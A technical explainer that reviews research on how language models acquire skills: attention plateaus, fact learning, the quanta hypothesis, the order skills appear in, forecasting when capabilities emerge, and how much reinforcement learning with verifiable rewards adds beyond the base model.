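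These results probably overstate the gain, because the researchers chose heads by their effect on the same prompt they used to measure it. They also left out heads whose attention was shifting towards the first token from every position, although many of these ranked highly. In the 410-million-weight models, they did check whether they would have chosen the same heads using other copying prompts. On average, 23% of the heads chosen for either of two prompts were chosen for both, compared with about 5% for random choices. In one seed the overlap was only 7%.

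The patch also goes back only one checkpoint. It shows that the earlier model lacked only the right attention, but not how long everything else it needed took to develop. All the models had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple. More complex abilities, such as writing a working program, could depend on stored knowledge or on several missing parts at once.

### A task with a known attention pattern

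Ordinary text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani's team also built tasks that do. In the linear-map task, the model sees a row of random bits and must produce a second row. Each output bit is the parity of a few input bits: 0 if they contain an even number of ones, and 1 if the number is odd. Here is a small example with the input 1 0 1 1:

| Output bit | Depends on input bits | Their values | Parity |
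|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 and 3 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 and 4 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 and 4 | 0, 1 | 1 |

The output is 0 1 0 1. The model trains on many such rows and has to learn the second column from them. Finding only one of the two relevant bits does not help, because the other is equally likely to change the answer or leave it alone. Partial progress brings so little reward that a long plateau is unsurprising.

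The main experiment trained a one-layer transformer with eight heads on a task with 16 bits, where each output depended on three of them. The loss fell in separate jumps, one for each output bit the model learned. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000, for example, two heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing on the right inputs for one bit. Models trained with different seeds learned the bits in different orders.

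Whether the model learned the task depended on the length of the row and the number of relevant bits. With 8 input bits, it could learn any version. With 16, the hardest versions were those in which each output depended on about half the bits. With 32, it learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps unless each output depended on one bit or on all of them.

*Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* suggests that the model is in effect searching through possible patterns. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits from 16, but 12,870 ways to choose 8. The number of patterns cannot be the whole explanation, since there are only 496 ways to choose 2 bits from 32, and the models failed at that. Longer inputs also seem to make the search harder, regardless of the number of patterns.

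The team then supplied the right pattern by adding a constant to the attention scores at the relevant positions, and the model learned smoothly and almost immediately. When each output depended on 8 of 16 bits, the model had made almost no progress in 10,000 steps without the pattern, but with it the model finished in under 1,000.

A second task gave similar results. In it, each cell in a row changes according to its own value and those of its two neighbours, under a rule that the model must infer from earlier rows. The right pattern is always the same narrow window, yet longer rows produced longer plateaus. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers supplied the pattern, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps, regardless of row length. The longer plateaus may not be due to length alone, because the team kept the number of tokens per step constant, so longer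 rows also meant fewer examples per step.

More attention heads helped on both tasks. The essay compares them to lottery tickets, since each head has its own chance of finding the right pattern. That may be why larger models learn sooner. But larger Pythia models differ in other ways, and extra layers made the linear-map task harder. The patterns in these tasks depend on position, whereas an induction head has to find its target by content. Baherwani and colleagues note that patterns that depend on content may behave differently.

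### Why the plateau ends suddenly

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, offer a mathematical explanation. In their simplest model, only one of T tokens matters for the answer. Let a be how strongly attention favours that token, and w how far the other weights have learned what to do with it. Both start at zero, and early in training they follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1+a}{T\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{w}{T\sqrt{d}}$$

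where d is the number of values that describe each token. At first w grows slowly, because attention is spread over all T tokens and most of what reaches the weights is irrelevant. Attention has no reason to favour the right token until w has grown a little. After that, each speeds up the other and growth becomes exponential. The plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to T√d, so doubling the length of the input slightly more than doubles the wait. Repeating the relevant token B times within the input cuts the wait by a factor of about B.

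Ordinary two-layer transformers behaved similarly, though the plateau grew more slowly with length, at about T^0.8. For another task, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time a simplified transformer takes to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length. The equations also imply that giving w a head start should shorten the plateau, but Gopalani and Hu saw little benefit from supplying a finished feed-forward network. Feedback between the two parts is plausible in general, but which part delays the other may depend on the task.

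### How a model learns facts

Learning to recall facts from the weights, rather than find them in the prompt, involves a similar plateau. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with about 44 million weights on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and home city. The researchers tested the models on new wordings, so remembering a sentence was not enough.

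The models first learned how common each answer was, such as which cities appeared most often. Their loss then plateaued at the level an ideal model would reach using those frequencies but no information about individuals. They began to connect people with their own details only after this plateau. The plateau's length was nearly proportional to the number of people.

To find out what was happening during the plateau, Zucchet's team started new training runs in which the model used attention patterns from a saved checkpoint of an earlier run. Patterns saved later in the plateau helped more, and patterns saved after the plateau eliminated it in the new run. Their explanation is that until attention connects "Cairo" to the person's name, the training signal from predicting the wrong city is spread over irrelevant words. Patterns from very early in training were worse than those of an untrained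 model, probably because they concentrated attention on words that indicate the type of fact and put too little on the name.

Attention is not the only possible cause. The same three stages appeared in recurrent networks, which carry information forward from token to token instead of using attention. A model also has to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the details belong to that person. This requirement would fit the longer plateau for larger populations.

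*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) also found progress hidden within such a plateau. Models learned the wording of the sentences first and the tokens that identify people later. A correct answer needs all of these, so accuracy rose only once the models had learned the slowest part. The timing also depends on whether knowing a fact means recalling it or recognising it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that these two abilities appear at different points in training, in the same order across several families of models.

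In Zucchet's experiments, the plateau was shorter when some people appeared in the data much more often than others. The model learned to connect names with details sooner, but then took longer to learn about the rarer people. Training on a small group first and then on everyone gave better results than a fixed mixture.

As soon as the models began to recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. Fine-tuning the models on new people damaged their recall of the original people within a few hundred steps, before they had learned much about the new ones. The models' attention patterns hardly changed meanwhile, so the damage was probably to the associations stored in their feed-forward layers.

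## In what order are skills learned, and can their arrival be predicted?

Models learn different skills at different times, often after a long plateau, even though their overall loss falls smoothly. A developer might want to predict which skill a model will learn next, when the model will learn it, or how well the finished model will perform. These predictions are largely separate. For example, a developer may be confident that a model will learn to add before it can solve word problems, without knowing whether it will ever solve them.

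### The quanta hypothesis

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a way for many sudden jumps to add up to a smooth curve. They suppose that models learn in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method for continuing a numbered list, and they call these pieces quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it. Some quanta help to predict far more tokens than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. The usefulness follows a power law, so that the k-th quantum helps on a share of tokens

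$$p_k \propto k^{-(a+1)}$$

where a is a positive constant.

Suppose also that each token depends on a single quantum, and that learning any quantum lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount. A model that has learned the first n quanta then has extra loss only on the tokens that need later ones. Adding up the shares of those tokens gives

$$L_n - L_\infty \propto \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

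where $L_n$ is the loss after n quanta and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain after all of them. The loss on any one token falls in a single jump, but the average over all tokens falls as a smooth power law.

If a = 0.5, about 7.6% of the removable loss remains after a model has learned 100 quanta, and half of that, about 3.8%, remains after 400, because 4^(−0.5) is one half. But the 400th quantum helps on only an eighth as many tokens as the 100th. If a model must see a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, it needs eight times as much data to reach the 400th. In general, the remaining loss falls with the amount of data D as $D^{-a/(a+1)}$. It falls with model size N as $N^{-a}$ if every quantum takes up the same number of weights.

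Real language models improve much more slowly than in this example. Michaud's team measured an exponent of 0.083 for model size across six Pythia models. With that exponent, a model would need about 4,200 times as many skills to halve its remaining loss.

The team first tested the idea on an artificial dataset of 500 parity problems. Each input named one of the problems and supplied 100 random bits, and the answer was the parity of three bits specific to that problem. The problems' frequencies followed a power law with a = 0.4, so some were much more common than others. Small networks learned the problems roughly in order of frequency. The loss on each problem dropped suddenly, while the average loss followed a power law. The mechanism can therefore work on data with the right structure, but it is less clear that ordinary text has it.

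In the Pythia models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one model size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta, which would explain the gradual improvement. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because it fits both sudden and gradual curves. The study had only one run per size, so some of the apparent jumps may be noise.

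The researchers then looked for quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those whose loss had similar gradients, on the assumption that the model uses the same weights to predict them. Many of the groups made sense, such as one made up of cases where the model had to continue a sequence of numbers. Group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, while the theory implies 1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but not strong evidence for it.

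### What the hypothesis leaves out

The derivation orders skills by frequency alone. Its biggest omission is that some skills depend on others. For example, a model that multiplies long numbers step by step must first learn to multiply single digits, however often long multiplication appears in its training data. Michaud's team acknowledge that quanta may form a hierarchy, in which some are prerequisites for others. They also call the idea that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest assumption".

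The original model also treats network size and data as separate limits on how many skills a network learns, although larger networks usually learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version in which size and data jointly set the limit. Repeating text does not create new rare skills, so the benefit of a larger network depends on how much unique text is available.

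Another problem is the quanta model's assumption that a skill needed half as often takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts the effect of network size well but usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps. The paper's alternative, the Domino model, gives the same scaling exponent for network size and training steps. This looks closer to published results, but the Domino model also disagrees with observations in some cases. Frequency cannot be the only influence on timing, since a language model may be slow to find the right attention pattern even when examples are plentiful.

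Michaud and colleagues suggest that developers could forecast a capability by estimating how often that capability would help a model predict its training text. They did not try this, and it would be difficult for a complex ability that draws on many skills.

### Do different models learn skills in the same order?

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a stronger claim, that models learn skills in a stable order and learn the parts of a task before the whole. They call this the implicit curriculum hypothesis.

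The researchers wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", translating a word or naming a country's capital. Another 38 composite tasks combined simple skills, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models came from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion weights. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints per model, all from within the first trillion tokens of training. In the main comparison, a task counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model gave exactly the right answer at least 80% of the time.

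The models learned copying and simple pronoun questions first. Changing between upper and lower case came next, then word forms such as plurals, then tasks that need knowledge, such as translation. Harder tasks and many of the composite tasks came last.

Liu's team compared pairs of models using a rank correlation, which is 1 if both models learn the tasks in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlations ranged from .64 to .93, with a mean of .81. The lowest was between the smallest and largest models, Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B. Two LLM360 models had a correlation of .87 even though one was trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

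The paper reports 45 pairs of models, but its text lists only nine models, which would make 36 pairs. The table of correlations includes a tenth model, Pythia 2.8B, which brings the total to 45. Without that model the mean correlation would be .82, so the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.

The conclusion depends on how "learned" is defined. The strong agreement holds for fixed accuracy thresholds, with a mean correlation of .86 at a threshold of 50%. Liu and colleagues also tried relative thresholds, which count a task as learned once a model reaches a given fraction of its own best score. The mean correlation then fell to .53 for half the best score and .50 for 80% of it. For Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B, the correlation was .72 with the fixed 50% threshold but only .09 with the relative one.

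A model can pass a relative threshold while still unable to do the task. If its best score is 4%, for example, it passes the halfway mark at 2%. The fixed thresholds therefore better indicate when a model becomes able to do a task. But the headline figure overstates how much the models agree on how progress unfolds. Tasks that a model never learned tied for last place in its ranking, so part of the agreement may be about which tasks are too hard rather than the order in which the models learned the others.

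Composite tasks were usually learned after their parts, but there were many exceptions. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite appeared no earlier than either part. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in 3 before both. So 29% of cases broke the predicted order, even though ties were counted as following it.

All three of the strongest exceptions involved giving a first letter. The paper's example of the simple version asks for the first letter of a sentence, while the composites use a single word, so the supposed part may have been harder than the composites. Conversely, a composite may come later just because it is harder, whether or not the model builds it from the parts the researchers had in mind.

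Liu's team also predicted the learning curves of composite tasks without using the scores the model got on those tasks during training. For each task, they averaged the model's activations on prompts it answered correctly. They estimated the missing curve from the curves of tasks with similar activations. Across nine models, average R-squared values ranged from .68 to .84, where 1 would mean the predicted curve had exactly the right shape.

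A predicted curve can have the right shape but still be too high or too low. For Pythia 410M, the R-squared was .68, but the predictions were off by about 20 percentage points on average. When the researchers used only simple tasks to make the predictions, the average error rose for every model, typically by about 13 points. So simple tasks alone do not seem to be enough to fully predict how composite tasks develop. The method uses other tasks' curves from the same period of the same run, and the model must already answer some prompts correctly, so these predictions are not forecasts.

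### When will a skill appear?

A stable order is not enough to predict when a skill will arrive. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varies between seeds, so a forecast for an individual run needs some signal from that run.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when induction will appear from the strength of an earlier attention head that the induction head relies on. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the seed, and recorded when this earlier head reached a set strength. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after that point. Howe used 15 of the runs to set a 300-step window for the prediction, and induction appeared within the window in all 15 of the others.

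Training loss ranked the runs equally well, but it gave only about 50 steps' warning because the capability was already forming by the time the loss dropped.

Howe fixed the rule in advance and tested it on two new set-ups, where it was right for 19 of 20 runs. But halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the signal and induction. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the step at which the signal appeared was typically 84% of the step at which induction appeared, so after a signal at step 5,000, the rule would predict induction at about step 5,950. This rule was right for all five runs in a further test at a new learning rate.

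False alarms are a more serious problem. In one artificial language, Howe prevented induction from developing, but the earlier head was useful for a different reason, so it formed anyway and set off the alarm in all ten runs. The false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in the model's behaviour. These results show that timing can be predictable within a run, but only for one capability in tiny models, and only because researchers already knew what comes before induction. As Howe points out, most of the capabilities people worry about have no known precursor.

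Forecasting across model sizes is difficult for another reason. If every small model performs at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, got around this by training weak models on the task itself. Fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved that threshold further. The researchers described this with

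$$\text{score} = A \max(E(D) - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E(D) = k(\log D)^{\alpha} + C$$

where L is the pretraining loss, D the number of fine-tuning examples, and E(D) the loss at which the score starts to rise. They estimated the other letters by fine-tuning checkpoints of a 3-billion-weight model on different amounts of data. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in a normal prompt, which gave the loss at which an ordinary, prompted model should start to improve.

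Tests of the method used models with 7 and 13 billion weights. The method could predict the threshold for MMLU using models trained with up to 4.3 times less computation than the first model to pass that threshold. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K (school-level maths word problems), 2.3 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

Snell and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss threshold. This margin is generous because, by the corrected version of Hoffmann's formula, a model with 7 billion weights and 140 billion training tokens would need about six times as much computation to lower its loss by 0.1. The comparison is rough because the training data differ, but the margin may be as large as the forecasts' lead. However, on all four tasks, the forecasts that used every available 3-billion-weight checkpoint were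 well inside the margin.

The team also forecast that Llama 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming test, at around 325 billion weights. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, so they could not check this.

### How well will a larger model do?

A developer can use a threshold to predict when a model will start to improve, but not what score it will reach. Developers usually forecast a score by plotting the results of smaller models against their loss or computation and extending the curve. Lourie and colleagues showed in 2025 that this fails on most tasks. They also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could reverse a comparison between models. At the same loss on web text, models trained on a corpus called RedPajama answered questions about conversations better than models trained on another, C4, but at the same loss on computer code, the C4 models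 did better.

Poor tuning may explain why some predictions fail. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues trained models with as few as 4 million weights and varied settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not recover even the usual scaling law for loss, but with 256 they could. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Even after careful tuning, small errors grow when researchers extend the curve to much larger models. Tuning also cannot help when every small model scores close to zero on the task itself.

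van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, dealt with near-zero scores by making the test easier in small steps. They showed models the beginning of a worked solution, or the whole solution with some words hidden. In a third method, a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced the choice of each token. They then fitted one formula to all the results:

$$\text{accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\right)$$

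C is the logarithm of the training computation or of the model's size, H is the amount of help, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. F is a minimum score, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and the β values are constants. Because C and H are added, extra help has the same effect as multiplying the computation or size by some factor. A small model's results with help therefore indicate how a larger model should do without it. The researchers set H to zero to forecast the real test.

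Their clearest test used Delphi, a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of computation. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and forecast the GSM8K score of one trained with 10²³, a thousand times more. The larger model scored 25.9%, and the forecast was within 3 percentage points of that. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low.

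The method also did well on difficult maths and expert-level questions with several families of post-trained models. Across all the comparisons, its median error was 4.3 points, compared with 21 points for standard curves. The standard method predicted from two small Qwen2.5 models that the 32-billion-weight version would score nearly 100% on AIME, a maths competition. The larger model actually scored 12%, and the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

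This is a large improvement, but the best Delphi forecasts needed several seeds at most sizes. With one seed per size, the average error over nine choices of training models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The third method also needs a suitable stronger model. The simpler hints need only written solutions, but on Delphi, when the gap in computation exceeded tenfold, one gave forecasts that were too low and the other gave forecasts that were too high. Averaging the two helped. The forecasts were also made after the larger models had been trained, and were tested against held-back results.

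Worked solutions can help predict performance without any hints. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran expert solutions through a model and measured, for example, how often the expert's next token was among the model's top choices. They combined 80 such measures, weighted using known scores on other tasks. The combined measure ranked 18 reasoning models on unfamiliar tests with an average correlation of .81, compared with .36 for loss on web text. This is consistent with the finding that models with the same training data and loss have similar skills, because these models came from different families with different data.

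Patel's team also used early checkpoints to predict scores later in a training run. Over an 18-fold increase in computation, their method had about half the error of other methods.

Even a reliable ranking of models depends on the measure used. Van Adrichem and colleagues compared seven models that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Ranking them by average score and by pass@50, the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts, gave almost unrelated orders. A model that often solves a few problems can have a higher average score but a lower pass@50 than one that rarely solves each of many problems.

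*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* notes that post-training can shift scores. A forecast for a base model may therefore not hold for the product its developer releases.

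## How much of what reinforcement learning adds was already in the base model?

Pretraining gives a model the correct next token at every position. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model has to write a correct solution itself before training can make similar solutions more likely. This is why some researchers think RLVR mainly makes models more reliable on problems they could already sometimes solve.

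### One update, step by step

The popular version of RLVR that compares several answers to the same problem is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each answer gets a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and then an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. In a simplified form given by Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, the weights θ then move in the direction

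$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

where G is the number of answers and $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $y_i$ for problem q. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and answers with a negative one become less probable.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 2.65, so rarer successes are reinforced more strongly. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

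If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts at it will all fail 92% of the time and give no training signal. At a success rate of 0.1%, that rises to over 99%. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) describes this as a basic limit of RLVR, which can reinforce a correct solution only if the model produces one.

A model may still learn to solve a problem that the base model failed on every attempt, because training on other problems changes the same weights. When Wen and colleagues repeated a published training run, they tracked the training problems that the base model had failed in all 64 attempts. Accuracy on these rose too, though more slowly than on the rest. The base model could probably have solved some of them with enough attempts.

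The reward also doesn't show which part of an answer was good. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats each token as a separate choice, with a single reward at the end. In GRPO, all the tokens in an answer share its advantage, so training makes a mistaken step more likely if the final answer happens to be right.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe a typical small run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion weights, on 128 problems per step, with eight attempts at each. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 7% to 41% in the first 50 steps and levelled off at just over 50% after about 150 steps. The share of attempts with no valid final answer fell from 41% to 3%, so part of the improvement came from finishing answers properly.

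### Giving the base model hundreds of attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RLVR on maths, programming and image-based problems. Their maths tests covered Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and a Llama model with 8 billion. The trained versions did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths and science questions, the share of problems solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher for the 32-billion-weight base model than for its trained version.

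The team also trained the 7-billion-weight model themselves on 2,000 hard maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Solved per attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the single-attempt gain came in the first 150 steps, when the number of problems the model could solve given many attempts barely changed. Later steps added little to the single-attempt score and left more problems unsolved even after many attempts. When Yue and colleagues compared six RLVR algorithms on the same test, the trained models solved between 67.0% and 69.7% of problems within 256 attempts, and three of the six did slightly better than the base model. The evidence that RLVR adds few new solutions is stronger than the evidence that it removes old ones, because any loss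 depends on the algorithm and the length of training.

The two models also solved much the same problems. Of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 maths competition, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

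To check whether the trained model's solutions were new, the researchers measured the probability the base model assigned to them. They were about as probable as the base model's most likely answers. This is weak evidence that the solutions were not new, because the comparison used only two problems.

The base models achieved these results without worked examples in the prompt, which would normally have helped them. For someone who needs a single answer, though, raising the success rate from 10% to 28% is a large improvement whether or not the model has gained a new ability. Yue's team also left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much longer training.

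### Could the base model be getting lucky?

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that such lucky guesses make pass@k misleading when k is large. It proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a given share of attempts, such as 5%, are right. This makes lucky guesses count for much less, but it does the same to genuine solutions that the model rarely finds.

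To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems, which the model solved on fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, they removed problems that looked easy to guess and found a properly reasoned solution for five of six, excluding an ambiguous case. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test.

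These judgements are harder than they look. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as examples of correct reasoning reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel out. It adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905.

Wen and colleagues tried to check reasoning on a larger scale. They counted a correct answer only if the steps leading to it also passed a check by another language model. They called this score CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The difference was small on two easier sets, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

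They also offered a reason why rewarding only final answers should improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer with probability α and flawed reasoning with a lower probability β, and a share p of attempts are sound. With many attempts per problem, the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

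where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and p is 0.3, sound attempts get about +1.0 on average and flawed ones −0.43. Any single lucky answer still gets the same reward as a sound one. If a bad habit happens to produce right answers more often than careful work does, training will strengthen the habit, as Wen's team acknowledge.

The stricter score is only as reliable as the model doing the checking. In September 2026, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo tested this in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. The judge that Wen's team had used approved 90% of the undamaged solutions and 92% of those with one number changed in the middle. It also approved 71% of solutions whose final answer was wrong. Two larger judges rejected most plainly wrong answers but were equally poor at detecting the changed number.

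Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the stricter score now differs little from ordinary pass@k. With 64 attempts, it was on average 19.7 points lower for Qwen2.5 models, but only 4.1 points lower for newer ones. The judges reject many of the older models' solutions, but nobody has shown that these rejections are correct. Wen's result is therefore weak evidence that the base model was guessing, and the programming tests are better evidence that it often was not.

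### Borrowing a few of the trained model's choices

Zhang and colleagues approached the question differently in October 2026. Instead of counting what the base model could solve, they changed how it wrote its answers and measured how much of the benefit of training each change reproduced. They call this share the recovery:

$$R = \frac{\text{score with the change} - \text{base score}}{\text{trained score} - \text{base score}}$$

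The main test was the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RLVR raised the single-attempt score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%.

One explanation for such gains is that RLVR merely sharpens the base model, making its most likely answers even more likely. The team tested this with power sampling, which aims to choose whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so an answer twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On MATH-500, a set of easier problems, this recovered 18% to 27% of RLVR's gain across three pairs of models. On AIME it brought no consistent improvement, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%. Sharpening favours likely answers whether right or wrong, so it helps only when the right answer is already fairly likely. The team tried only one main setting of the method and capped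 answers at 8,192 tokens, so other versions might do better.

They then generated text using both models together. At each step, both models read the same text so far. If they agreed on the most probable next token, the base model sampled a token as usual. If they disagreed, the software inserted the trained model's top choice, and both models continued from there. The base model wrote about 96% of the tokens, yet the score rose to 18.4%, a recovery of 90.5% (95% interval 77% to 109%).

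| How the base model wrote its answers | Solved per attempt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10.0% | 0% |
| Power sampling at selected positions | 9.8% | none |
| Starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Starting with "Alright", then its own top choice at each disagreement | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's top choice at each disagreement | 18.4% | 90.5% |

The results were similar for other models. On MATH-500, borrowing recovered all of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

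A few tokens borrowed from the trained model can have a large effect because everything the base model writes next builds on them. In one successful answer, the base model had just worked out a total of 809 when it borrowed the token "Wait", and it went on to check whether it had counted anything twice. With borrowing, the average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the trained model's. The number of borrowed tokens also isn't that small, since 4% of 6,217 is about 250 per answer.

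The words that look most like careful thinking were not enough to recover the full gain. Every answer that used borrowed tokens began with "Alright", as the trained model's answers usually do, but that word alone recovered only about a third of the gain. The trained model also writes "Wait" far more often than the base model. When Zhang's team forced "Wait" at positions chosen by a fixed rule, the score fell to 4.5%, probably because the rule interrupted reasoning that was going well. In the successful answers they examined, three quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

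Borrowing requires running both models at every step, and the trained model supplies the better token, so the result doesn't show that 90% of the trained model's ability was already in the base model. Similarly, a weak chess player who gets a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25 may win many more games, but much of the skill still comes from the grandmaster. The base model's uncertainty is a good guide to where training has changed the probabilities most, but not to which token should go there. When the base model used its own top choice at the points of disagreement, it gained only 1.5 points beyond the effect of "Alright".

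Borrowing did show that single-attempt scores can improve without reducing variety. In a larger run, the base model and the trained model solved almost the same share of the 120 problems within 256 attempts, 61.6% and 61.4%. The base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5%. That lead is statistically significant over the trained model but narrowly misses significance over the unaided base model. Using the trained model for 92% of attempts and the base model for the rest gave only 61.45%, so the advantage comes from combining the two within each answer. The trained model's pass@256 therefore understates how useful its individual token choices are. But Zhang and colleagues note that this does not prove that training created solutions the base model could never have produced.

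### Where the opening words get their power

In some models, the first words of an answer matter much more. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) looked for short openings that improve a base model's answers. They listed 20 openings the model was already likely to use, tried each on 30 problems, and kept the one whose final answers agreed with each other most often, without looking at the correct answers.

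For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay", two tokens in total. Forcing the model to start its answers this way raised its single-attempt score on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RLVR-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised the score from 72% to 87%. Longer answers alone don't explain these gains, since some other openings doubled the length and lowered the score.

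RLVR made these same openings more common, raising their probability from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models mostly continued the same way, so much of RLVR's effect in these models was to make a good start more likely.

Wang's team traced the effect to Olmo's mid-training, where "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples. To test whether this was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a smaller, 10-billion-token version of the data and retrained the model. Answers starting with "Chicken" had scored 2.4% before the change, because the model tended to write about chickens. Afterwards they scored 37.2%, nearly the same as answers starting with "Okay" in that model. "Okay" still worked, probably because the model had learned the association before mid-training. When the team also attached "Okay"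 to short quiz questions in the data, answers starting with it usually turned into another question, and the score fell to 0.2%.

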